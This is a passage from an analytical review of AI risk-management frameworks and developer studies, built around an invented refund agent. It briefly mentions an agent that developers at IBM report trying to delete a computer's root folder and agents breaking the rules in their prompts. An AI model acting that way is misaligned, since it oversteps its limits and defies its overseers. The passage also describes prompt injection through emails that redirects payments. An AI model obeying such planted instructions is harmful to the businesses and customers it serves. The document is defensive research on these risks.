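The refund agent is one invented system, so the gaps it exposes in the general frameworks may be specific to it. Three groups of researchers have looked for gaps without an example system, by reading the frameworks' texts, then sorting what they found into categories and counting it.

### Sixteen frameworks from 2022

Xia and colleagues wanted to study frameworks that organisations used in practice, so they left out academic proposals and kept only frameworks with a "relatively concrete" method of assessment. One researcher scored each candidate for concreteness (1, 0.5 or 0), and two others reviewed the scores. Nine of the 16 frameworks they kept came from government agencies. Two researchers extracted the data separately and settled their differences by discussion, but the study does not report how often they differed.

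This selection left out the vaguest documents of the time, so the results probably make the field look better than it was.

| Feature | Result among the 16 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Mitigations | 5 specify them, 7 include them without specifying them clearly, 4 have none |
| Stages of the system's life cycle | 9 name the stages they cover, 7 don't |
| People involved | 10 name them, but 9 of those 10 leave out roles such as architects |
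| Risks that remain after mitigation, or that mitigation creates | 2 mention them, briefly |
| Resources needed for each step | None give details |

Only NIST's framework names a wider range of people. The other nine get their information mainly from managers, data scientists and developers, who can describe the data and the intended use. The person who decided that the same model should read emails and call a payment tool may never see the questionnaire. In a small company, that person is probably one of the developers, so it matters less that the frameworks don't list that role.

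The neglect of risks after mitigation is more serious. In the framework from the Australian state of New South Wales, the question is simply "Are there any residual risks?" Most of the 16 frameworks would not prompt a team to ask whether a stricter fraud check would turn away more honest customers.

### Concreteness and connectedness

Xia and colleagues treat concreteness as relative because managers may find a question concrete while the developers who have to act on it find it impractical. If the retailer's questionnaire included "Does the system have safeguards against manipulated input?", a director could answer yes or no, but an engineer would learn nothing about what the payment tool should accept.

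Their remedy is connectedness, which means that each general demand rests on a more specific technique at the level below, such as a design pattern. By this standard, a high-level document can be good if it leads to something an engineer can use. They also want clarity, so that managers know which inputs, people and resources an assessment needs even if they don't understand the technique.

They accuse many frameworks of trivialising concreteness, or looking specific without offering a solution. They describe three ways of doing this:

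- A framework applies an old concept to AI and stops there, for example by noting that AI risks exist and that organisations must identify, document and mitigate them.
- It names an AI problem and divides it into types, such as bias from the data and bias from the algorithm, but has no remedy for any of them.
- It refers readers to an older framework that may not suit AI.

A document might list the body of an email, an attachment and a linked web page as places where injected instructions can reach the retailer's agent. It would look detailed, but the retailer could read it and leave the agent unchanged. The criticism is still a little harsh on such lists, because a team that doesn't know attachments can carry instructions won't protect the agent against that risk.

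The study's counts are now out of date. It used the second draft of NIST's framework, from August 2022, and NIST published the final version five months later. Since then NIST has added its generative AI profile, ISO and IEC have published standards 42001 and 42005, Canada has expanded its questionnaire, and security organisations have published catalogues of attacks on agents. A new study would probably find more mitigations, but it would probably still describe NIST's framework as non-prescriptive, since the final version also consists of outcomes.

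### The UK toolkit

One of the four frameworks that Xia and colleagues coded as having no mitigations is the *AI and data protection risk toolkit* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The toolkit is a spreadsheet for reducing the risks that an organisation's AI systems pose to individuals' rights and freedoms. Using it is voluntary. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says it can support a data protection impact assessment and that organisations should return to it at different phases of a system's life.

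The toolkit has ten risk areas, most of them based on principles in UK data protection law. UKAuthority's *ICO unveils AI data protection risk toolkit* lists fairness, transparency, security, storage limitation and meaningful human review among them. For each risk, the toolkit gives practical steps in three grades: what an organisation must do by law, should do as best practice, and could do as an optional extra. Other columns record the steps taken, the owner of the control, its status and the completion date.

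A retailer that filled in this spreadsheet for the refund agent would have a usable risk register for harm to customers. The wrongful refusals belong under fairness. Storage limitation covers how long to keep the log, and human review covers what staff do with the claims in their queue. The toolkit is not meant to address fraud against the retailer. The spreadsheet has columns for the control and its owner, but UKAuthority mentions no column for the component where the risk arises or for a test the control must pass.

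It is hard to see why the ICO's AI risk toolkit counts as a framework without mitigations. UKAuthority's *ICO launches AI risk toolkit* reports that the beta version included suggestions for best practice to "manage or mitigate the risks". Xia and colleagues describe the toolkit as a spreadsheet in which users can check whether they have followed recommended practices. Recoding it would only reduce the number of frameworks without mitigations from four to three, but the example shows that such counts depend on what a coder accepts as a mitigation.

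Users should also check the toolkit's legal steps against current law, because the ICO's page carries a notice that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force.

### An audit for security gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a line-by-line audit of the ICO toolkit, NIST's AI framework and ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list. Five researchers looked for "security concerns", defined as recommendations or policies that could compromise security if an organisation implemented them as written. They sorted the concerns by cause: a process without enough instructions, an ambiguous specification, weak data protection, or a control that nobody could enforce.

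The researchers found 136 concerns, of which 78 were in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. (One table in the paper swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI.) Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. However, they discarded concerns they couldn't agree on, and it is unclear from the paper whether they calculated alpha before or after doing so. If they calculated it afterwards, the figures overstate how often independent readers would object to the same sentences.

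Many of the individual criticisms are sound. NIST's material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and to regular tracking without specifying a frequency or method. The ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it. That last criticism is the most useful to an engineer, because threat modelling starts from a map of data flows.

Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, chosen mainly from the more serious ones. A concern stood only if at least three of the four accepted it. The researchers dropped 12 concerns, nine of them about NIST, because the experts saw no danger in the wording or thought that specialists could apply it safely. For example, the researchers had considered the advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but the experts persuaded them that a company could enforce it by documenting each consultation.

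### What the audit's percentages measure

The audit's best-known result is that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The "identified risks" are the researchers' own criticisms of the framework's text. They rated each criticism for likelihood and severity, and 69.23% is the share they rated high or extremely high. The figure does not measure the share of AI systems' risks for which the framework has no control.

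A framework with a single flaw, rated high, would score 100% on this measure. One with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50% and look better.

The published percentages also don't match the risk ratings in the same paper:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
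| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The paper's own counts put the three frameworks within three percentage points of each other, so they don't support the ranking in the last column. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%. Inconsistent definitions may explain part of the mismatch. A likely concern of moderate severity counts as high-risk in the formula for the percentage, but the risk matrix in the appendix rates it as medium.

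Two of the other metrics have a deeper problem. One is the Root Cause Vulnerability Score, the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from each cause. The paper reports an average of 0.25 for NIST and the ICO and 0.33 for ALTAI, and interprets ALTAI's higher figure to mean that its weaknesses are concentrated. But shares of a total add up to one, so the average over four causes is always 0.25. ALTAI's average is 0.33 only because its concerns fall under three causes.

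The Attack Vector Potential Index should show how exposed a framework leaves its users to attack. ALTAI does worst, with 0.51 against about 0.3 for the others. For each cause, the researchers multiply its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, then add up the results. If the two shares are about equal, the index for ALTAI's 19, 5 and 4 concerns is

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51

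The index measures how unevenly the concerns are spread across the causes. A document with one trivial flaw would get the maximum score of 1, so the index doesn't provide evidence about attackers.

The remaining metric, the Risk Severity Index, is the average of likelihood times severity. It ranges from 9.21 for ALTAI to 10.54 for NIST, out of a possible 20. That difference is small for ratings based on judgement, and multiplying such ratings causes further problems.

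The remaining finding is the list of vague passages, and the main objection to it is that two of the audited documents are not security standards. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data and rights, and the EU's expert group wrote ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. The researchers accept this and say that their target is the mismatch between what the documents cover and how organisations use them. That is a reasonable target, but they didn't study how any organisation uses the documents. They audited each document alone and assumed perfect implementation. In practice, a company may combine the NIST framework with a security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001.

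The incidents in the paper illustrate the damage that poor security can do, but they don't show that following one of these frameworks caused it. They include the Anthem data breach of 2015 and a 2017 Cloudflare bug that leaked customers' data, both of which happened before any of the three documents existed.

### The AI Act, requirement by requirement

In the third study, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into single requirements. They took the smallest numbered units of Articles 8 to 15 and divided any that contained several obligations. From the resulting 111 candidates, they removed permissions, duties of the European Commission, sentences that only introduce a list, and all of Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles after it. That left 87 requirements in Articles 9 to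 15.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified each requirement as addressing an AI-specific source of risk (such as biased training data), calling for a process, or calling for a document. The raters also stated their confidence, and more confident votes counted for more.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
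| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **27 (31.03%)** | **40 (45.98%)** | **20 (22.99%)** |

Schnitzer and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.69 for the classification as a whole, which is substantial agreement by a common convention. It was lower for AI-specific risk, the most relevant class here, at 0.61 overall and 0.46 for one pair of raters. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 of the 87 requirements, or about half, compared with about a third under the weighted vote.

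All four raters belong to the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that agreement in such a group shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but doesn't show that the categories are right. A lawyer might have classified some requirements differently.

More of the Act is relevant to engineers than the third of its requirements classed as having technical content. Engineers have to build the automatic logging that Article 12 requires, yet seven of that article's eight requirements are classed as process. Counting all seven as technical would raise the share of requirements with technical content to 34 of 87, or 39%. Article 9 has no requirements in the AI-specific class, although its preference for safer design over filters is a matter for engineers.

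Some of the most important controls aren't specific to AI. A payment tool that accepts any account number would be dangerous in ordinary software too. Requirements that do address AI-specific risks can still be vague. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and engineers have to work out what is appropriate.

The study's more practical result is a list of 40 risk sources, each with the passage of the Act it comes from. Prompt injection would fit under "adversarial input", a missing off switch under "unavailability of stopping functionality", and staff who approve refunds without reading them under "automation bias". A team can use the list to start looking for risks and to show which article each one relates to. Schnitzer and colleagues describe it as a minimum and warn against using it as a compliance checklist, because Article 9 covers every reasonably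 foreseeable risk, whether or not the Act names it.

### Texts and practice

AI developers also publish frameworks for catastrophic risks from their own models, such as help with making biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best governance provisions of all 12 would have scored 75%, so the low scores aren't the result of an impossible standard. None of the companies set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. The team did the work at SaferAI, which had helped one of the companies, G42,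 write its framework. Some scores are out of date, since Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues scored the documents at face value. They acknowledge that a company may publish little about its strong procedures or break the detailed promises it makes. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

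The other three studies have the same limit. Researchers can code a text to establish whether it contains a threshold, mentions a type of component or leads to a more specific document. They can also check whether several readers understand a sentence the same way. The method takes few resources and others can repeat it, which is how researchers find errors like those in the audit's percentages.

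Comparing the texts of frameworks doesn't show how companies use them. NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, which does no harm if a company sets a number and tests against it, but leaves engineers with no limit if the company copies the phrase into its own policy. Coding the framework's text can't show which of these is more common. To find out whether a more specific text leads to a safer refund agent, researchers would have to give different texts to comparable teams and test what they build.

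### Do general frameworks fail engineers?

These studies support a common argument that general frameworks fail engineers. Engineers have to work out which component a requirement applies to, what control to add and how to test it, and general frameworks stop before identifying the component. Unless another document or person reliably supplies the missing steps, teams will build worse systems, or at least systems whose safety depends on who is on the team.

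There is good evidence that general frameworks stop short of concrete guidance. Xia and colleagues found this even among the more concrete frameworks of 2022, and the audit's vague passages and the many process requirements in the AI Act support their finding. None of the text studies tested whether teams build worse systems as a result.

Defenders of general frameworks reply that the generality is deliberate, as it was at NIST. Schnitzer and colleagues make a similar point about the AI Act. EU product law traditionally sets essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, because the state of the art keeps changing and legislators can't usefully write it into a statute. This is a good response to the charge that the drafters were careless, but the approach helps engineers only if the more detailed documents exist.

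The European risk-management standard is still a draft, and NIST lists no profile for AI agents. Engineers can already use published design patterns and catalogues of attacks, but these came out after the NIST framework and aren't part of it. This is a lack of connectedness, in Xia and colleagues' sense, more than a fault in the general framework.

Defenders also argue that general documents stay current for longer. This argument has some merit, since OWASP has already had to follow its list of threats to language models with another for agents.

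But specific demands go out of date at different speeds. Thresholds and attack names change quickly, while a design constraint like the one on the refund agent's payments can outlast several models.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for security standards with "measurable, and technically grounded specifications" that are kept up to date as threats change. Such standards would have to specify which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate for each in its context. Answering those questions would quickly direct the retailer's team to the payment tool. Keeping the standards current would be expensive for the people who revise them and for the companies that have to check their systems against each new version.

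Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording lets a company adapt to new evidence, but it makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether the company has broken a commitment.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody supplies the missing steps. The four experts who judged some of NIST's vague wording harmless had between 10 and 36 years of experience, and people like that can read "evaluate security and resilience" and know what to test. A bank probably employs several such people and may have its own internal standard for tools that move money. A retailer with two developers and a deadline has only the general document, so the lack of detail probably causes problems mostly for small organisations.

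## Interviews and surveys of developers

When researchers ask developers what stops them from treating risks, some complain about vague wording, but more complain about the cost of controls, risks that belong to another team, and controls that work unreliably. This suggests that vague wording is not the main reason teams leave risks untreated.

### What 35 developers at IBM worried about

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 developers at one company, IBM. They came from different product teams, and all had dealt with risks in AI agents built for end users. Seven worked on customer support, so some of these products probably resemble the refund agent.

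In a questionnaire before the hour-long interview, each developer described their product, picked the three most worrying of eight principles, such as fairness or accountability, and rated how relevant the associated risks were to the product. The researchers then randomly picked five of the risks the developer had rated as relevant. In the interview, the developer ranked these five risks and explained the order, then drew a bow-tie analysis of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

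A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls go between the risk and the consequences. For the refund agent, the risk might be a payment to the wrong account. One cause is a hidden instruction in an email, and a payment tool that doesn't accept account numbers would keep that instruction from redirecting the payment. One consequence is that the retailer never recovers the money, and a one-day hold would protect against that.

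Nineteen developers mentioned inaccurate output, which gets worse when an agent builds on its own mistakes over many steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 leaks of personal or confidential information, and ten attacks on the tools and data an agent uses. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules in its prompt, and one of them said that such constraints are "not really constraints". The cybersecurity team had flagged another developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other folders.

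Lee and colleagues sorted these concerns into ten risks, none of which is unfair treatment of the people an agent serves. A team would classify the refund agent's wrongful refusals as inaccuracy, and could then easily miss that they mostly affect customers who write the local language badly.

The rankings help explain the omission. Developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), adoption by users (13), failures in production (12), legal compliance (11) or the aims of the business and its clients (9). Most of them reasoned like the assessor in the first section who starts from the company's objectives. The retailer's developers would probably also rank fraud above wrongful refusals, unless refused customers complained enough to threaten the product.

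Nine developers also considered how hard a risk would be to fix, and they tended to rank poorly understood problems higher and easy ones lower. That ranking makes sense for research effort but is a bad way to order a week's work. For example, restricting the payment tool to an order number might take an afternoon and would stop the worst attack on the refund agent.

### What the controls cost

The developers had built many controls. The right-hand column below gives an equivalent for the refund agent.

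| Control | Developers | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined actions, responses or output formats | 15 | The model that reads emails may return only an order number and a reason from a list |
| Validation of actions and results | 14 | A second model checks each payment against the refund policy |
| Filtering of data going in and out | 11 | Software masks card numbers in replies |
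| Access control | 9 | The lookup tool opens only the sender's own orders |
| Limits on tools and surroundings | 8 | The payment tool takes only an order number |
| Human approval or revision | 7 | Staff approve larger refunds |
| Simpler goals | 5 | The agent handles only damaged parcels |
| Timeouts | 3 | The agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts |

Twenty-two of the 35 participants said that controls add engineering work, the most common complaint in the study. Each control complicates an already complicated system, and someone has to maintain the control after release as new attacks appear. Twelve said that controls reduced the system's performance or usefulness. Six mentioned running costs, since an extra check takes computing time and money.

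Lee and colleagues' main conclusion from this is that developers often make agents safer by making them less like agents. Companies want agents because they can choose their own steps, use many tools and cope with unexpected requests, but several of the controls in the table limit that freedom. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent was more adaptable, but its results were not repeatable, and the team's agent now follows a "predefined workflow".

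The redesigned refund agent makes the same trade-off, since it leaves complicated claims to staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that it sends staff 200 more claims a month, and that they spend six minutes on each and cost the retailer 30 euros an hour. That is 20 hours, or 600 euros a month. By the estimate in the section on hazard analysis, the redesign prevents about 56 thefts a year, worth up to 11,200 euros, or about 930 euros a month. The retailer would therefore save up to about 330 euros a month overall. If the redesign sent staff 400 more claims a month instead of 200, the extra work would cost 1,200 euros, more than the saving on theft alone.

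A framework that lists controls without their drawbacks doesn't settle this decision. It might list human approval, restricted outputs and a filter, which are all sensible against prompt injection, but the retailer's engineers would still have to choose between them, and the choice depends on how many honest claims each one delays. No framework can contain the retailer's own figures, but it could name the usual drawbacks of each control, such as staff time, slower replies, upkeep or lost features, so that a team knows what to measure before choosing. Lee and colleagues propose design documents along these lines, in which a team records what freedom its agent relies on, what risks follow, and what each control would take away.

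Their conclusion applies less to some controls than to others. The refund agent never needed to choose a bank account, so removing that freedom barely makes it less useful. Access control and good logs also leave an agent free to choose its own steps. The conflict is greatest for an agent with a broad task, because nobody can list in advance which freedoms it will need.

### Controls that are hard to test

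Ten developers had trouble assessing risks, usually because they had no reliable set of correct answers. One, who worked on an agent for legal and compliance questions, said there was "almost no way" to call an answer correct or incorrect. Another couldn't get enough examples from the client's field. Developers who had a public benchmark doubted that it resembled real use.

The retailer can test part of its system more easily. The order record contains the right amount and destination, so software can check every test payment automatically. The retailer has no such record of whether a parcel arrived damaged, so people have to label past damage claims before it can test how well the agent judges them.

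Thirteen developers said mature controls for agents didn't yet exist, and 17 worried the available ones were inconsistent. Many of these controls are themselves language models, such as a second agent that checks the first one's work. One developer said of such controls, "You are introducing another point of failure."

Suppose the retailer adds such a checker, and tests show that it misses 10% of the agent's ordinary mistakes. If it also missed only 10% of the mistakes caused by hidden instructions, it would cut the attack success rate assumed earlier from 19.6% to about 2%. But if the checker reads the same email, the text that fooled the first model may fool it too, and the real rate could be much closer to 19.6%. The retailer won't know until it runs the injected emails through both models together.

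Some developers knew their controls were weak. One called their team's disclaimer about possible errors "a crappy solution".

### How far the IBM counts can be trusted

All 35 developers worked for one large company, which had an AI ethics board and software for AI governance. Developers at a small retailer with neither may well have less guidance and fewer colleagues to ask. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on risks, and developers who had never thought about them might have given very different answers.

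The counts show only how many people raised a subject in conversation. Nine developers mentioned access control, but each interviewee drew a bow-tie for only one risk, so the other 26 may have access controls that didn't come up. The interviewers asked about challenges and trade-offs for every preventive control, but their script had no set question about frameworks or standards. So it is unsurprising that 22 people talked about engineering cost and only nine about a lack of established practice or guidance, and these numbers can't establish that cost is the bigger problem.

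The study also relies entirely on what developers said about their own work, and nobody inspected the agents. A developer may sincerely describe a tool as restricted when it has a gap. The retailer's developer, for example, might forget that the lookup tool can open other customers' orders. Self-reports are therefore stronger evidence about what developers find difficult than about how safe their products are. Three IBM employees coded the transcripts, and researchers from outside the company took part in the discussions to limit bias.

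### Hazard analysis in 2022

Two earlier interview studies examined whether people who work on AI would use safety engineers' methods. Both date from 2022, before companies widely used AI agents, and are now mainly of historical interest.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. Only two were engineers, and the others were researchers, advisers and managers who dealt with social and ethical risks. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it. The results are first impressions from people who hadn't used the methods on a real system.

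Participants' impressions of FMEA and STPA were mostly favourable. They liked FMEA's ordered steps and the way STPA begins with the people who could lose something. Their concern about FMEA was that it doesn't prompt a team to think about the society in which a system operates. STPA was less familiar to them and would need cooperation between several teams. They were interested in it only if somebody could show that it worked. One researcher had found it very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA requires in its second step. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

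For the other, smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) contacted 37 people and interviewed eight: four from industry, three consultants and a university instructor. The researchers suspected the subject was sensitive because a company that knows about a risk may be liable for it. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so they could get approval to talk.

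Only one of the eight participants described a formal hazard analysis that the company tracked. Participants said that this was done mainly in regulated industries, and that some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for what they found. One participant had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the idea but found it too complicated for its schedule. Teams kept their results in spreadsheets, and one participant said this made it hard to trace the analysis to the system as it developed. Another knew of specialised software that the company wouldn't pay for.

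With eight volunteers, Martelaro and colleagues can show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

### Who has adopted the frameworks

Published survey figures on adoption depend heavily on the question asked. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) collected 351 responses online between February and May 2025. It recruited people through newsletters, industry partners and advertising, and 91% of respondents worked for organisations with operations in the United States. The company Pacific AI sponsored the survey, and some respondents came through its newsletter. Most results cover the 316 respondents whose organisations were at least considering generative AI.

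Respondents reported which rules and standards their organisation had taught its development teams about. Thirty per cent named NIST's AI framework. Among technical leaders, such as directors and engineering managers, 40% named it and 31% named ISO standards such as 42001 or 23894. These figures measure only training, and the survey has no figure for how many organisations apply ISO/IEC 42001 or hold a certificate for it.

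AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, reports a much higher figure, with 49% of surveyed organisations "aligning with" the NIST framework. That phrase could mean anything from a finished set of controls to a partly written plan. The two results could both be true, because a compliance department can align a company's policies with a framework that the company's engineers have never read.

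Academic evidence of a gap between knowing a framework and adopting it is thin. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) cites a 2025 article by F. H. Kolo for such a gap, but gives neither the article's sample nor the wording of its questions. Kolo's article may not be about AI, because its title refers to "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises" and "RMF" could also mean NIST's older Risk Management Framework for information security. In 2024 Dotan and colleagues called companies' use of the practices in NIST's AI framework "sporadic and selective at best".

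In Gradient Flow's survey, three quarters of organisations had a policy on how staff may use AI, 54% had a plan for responding to AI incidents, 48% monitored their AI systems in production, and 45% had a process for evaluating the risks of AI projects. Only 30% had taught developers about the NIST framework, so at least 15% had a risk evaluation process but hadn't taught developers the framework. The yes-or-no answers don't measure how good any of these processes are, and technical leaders have some reason to give flattering answers. The report also gives conflicting figures for the share of small companies that monitor their systems, 9% in one place and 29% in another.

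### Four reasons why risks stay untreated

The interviews and surveys support four explanations, and only unclear guidance is a fault in how frameworks are written.

The nine IBM developers who described a lack of established practice had to rely on their own judgement. One reported "zero resources available". Another missed having senior colleagues who had built agents before, a shortage that no document can fix. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, a programme manager said that teams without guidance struggled to decide "What's fair enough?" and worried about being liable if they got it wrong. A framework with worked thresholds would help such teams. But some participants in the same study wanted definitions of risk to stay loose, because strict ones might exclude new kinds of harm caused by new technologies.

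The surveys offer better evidence for lack of time. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of all respondents and 56% of technical leaders said their organisations put speed to market ahead of AI governance. Budget came next at 34%. At IBM, ten developers said that risk work competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure, partly because models and products changed faster than teams could evaluate new safeguards. A more detailed framework could save the retailer's team days of analysis if it supplied a ready-made constraint for payment tools, or use up those days if it added another 60 pages of outcomes to document.

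Other developers could see a risk but had no authority to deal with it. Fifteen of the 35 at IBM described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's component or fell outside what they saw as their job. One team depended on a tool with a vulnerability that its owners wouldn't fix soon, and had to work around it. Another developer said that once an agent was as reproducible as they could make it, the rest was "the organization's responsibility". Rismani and colleagues heard that the people who assess a component may have no power to act on their findings, and the simulated organisation discussed with the controlled tests is evidence of the same problem. NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for assigned roles and responsibilities, but a company can assign them without giving the named person any say over a release date.

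The shortage of tested controls is a problem for research and tooling to solve. If a framework required a proven way to stop a general-purpose agent from breaking its instructions, developers couldn't comply, however clearly the requirement was worded. Developers have better options for narrow tasks, since published design patterns already cover much of what the refund agent needs.

These explanations overlap. A developer who can't find guidance loses time looking for it, and a manager with no test results has little reason to delay a launch. None of the studies measured how changing one of these conditions affected the others, so they can't show which matters most.

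The obstacles probably vary with company size. If the retailer's two developers built the whole agent, they own nearly every component and can change the payment tool without asking another team. They are more likely to lack time and knowledge. In Gradient Flow's survey, 54% of respondents from companies with up to 500 employees said speed came first, and 40% said they lacked budget. Only about 14% of small companies reported familiarity with most of the major standards, so most of them would not currently read a framework, however well it was worded.

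## Controlled tests of risk ratings and framework use

A team that uses a framework usually rates each risk's likelihood and severity, multiplies the two ratings, and starts with the risks that score highest. This makes sense only if another competent team would give similar ratings and if the product is a meaningful number. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds up well.

### Seven raters and 895 harms

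The most direct evidence on how well raters agree comes from an experiment with a different purpose. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps people think of possible harms while they write prompts for a language model. To evaluate the tool, the researchers collected 895 different harms and gave each one to three of seven raters. All seven had experience in responsible AI, and four were also authors of the paper. The raters read the prompt and a short description of the application, but didn't know which tool had helped to produce the harm. They used a four-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would severely affect the person concerned.

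Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, whose formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each call 80% of harms "likely" without reading them will still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the harms. If two careful raters also each call 80% of harms "likely" and agree on 72%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. Wang and colleagues used weighted kappa, which treats a one-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a two-point gap.

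The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10, which makes no practical difference.) For seven of the 21 pairs of raters, agreement on severity was worse than chance. The four raters who classified the AI Act's requirements for Schnitzer and colleagues reached 0.69. Classifying a legal sentence is an easier task than imagining an accident, but it is the second task that fills a risk register. (The next section covers an agreement test of rules built from the ATLAS catalogue.)

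One of the 895 harms was a prompt injection attack on a tool that shortens emails. Three raters gave it 3, 1 and 3 for likelihood, and 2, 1 and 3 for severity. If the paper lists the raters in the same order both times, multiplying likelihood by severity gives 6, 1 and 9. The retailer in our example treats any risk that scores above 6, so it would treat this attack only if it used the third rater's scores.

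The raw ratings show more agreement than the kappas do. In the random sample that Wang and colleagues published, all three likelihood ratings are within one point of each other for 11 of the 14 harms listed for the email tool, mostly because the raters kept choosing 3. This agreement doesn't help a team much, because when nearly every risk in a register has the same rating, the team can't use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

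Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different backgrounds and experiences, and doubt that more or better raters would remove it. They may be right about a harm such as damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, which got likelihood ratings of 1, 4 and 3. A rater who knows how newsrooms use summarization tools will judge that likelihood differently from one who doesn't.

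But the set-up probably lowered agreement between the raters. They had no definition of "severely", whereas a company can define a severity of 3 as a loss of 1,000 to 10,000 euros. They also had only a few lines about each application. An injected instruction can do far more damage in a program that can send money than in one that shortens text, so a rater who doesn't know what the application is connected to has to guess. A team rating its own refund agent would probably agree more often than these seven people did, though perhaps partly because its members share the same blind spots.

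### Can a tool teach people to find harms?

The experiment involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing, without an aid, the harms that an email shortener could cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a program that detects toxic text, this time with one of three aids. Fourteen people used Farsight, which shows news reports of related incidents and has a language model suggest uses, affected people and harms. Fourteen used a reduced version of Farsight. The rest used a document that combined Microsoft's questions for modelling harms with a published list of harm types, the closest of the three aids to an ordinary framework. Finally, everyone listed harms for a program that summarises articles, again without an aid.

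In the final task, which everyone did without an aid, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first task, and users of the reduced version listed 3.00 more. Both groups had learned something in under an hour, but the experiment included no later session to check whether the learning lasted. Users of the document listed 0.14 fewer harms than in the first task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the document tired some of them out.

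At first, most participants started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from the people who might use the program and what could happen to them. An engineer who thinks first of technical failures will find the refund agent's double payment, but may need to imagine a customer who writes the language badly to find the wrongful refusals.

None of the aids significantly changed the average likelihood or severity of the harms. Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of similar quality. However, they measured quality using the ratings with kappas near 0.1, which are noisy enough that they could easily miss a real improvement or decline.

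Farsight also stopped at identifying harms. Several participants wanted to know what to do about them, and one said that learning about misuses they couldn't prevent made them anxious. The refund team could add three entries to its risk register after such a session without changing the payment tool.

### Agreement among experts since then

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk to society, such as fraud and the concentration of power. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. This procedure should remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, which the seven raters had no chance to correct.

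In one part of the study, the experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median. Where the median was 5, 81% of the results reached consensus. Where it was 3, only 14% did, even though ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all counted as agreement. In the other 86%, more than one expert in ten must have chosen 1 or 5.

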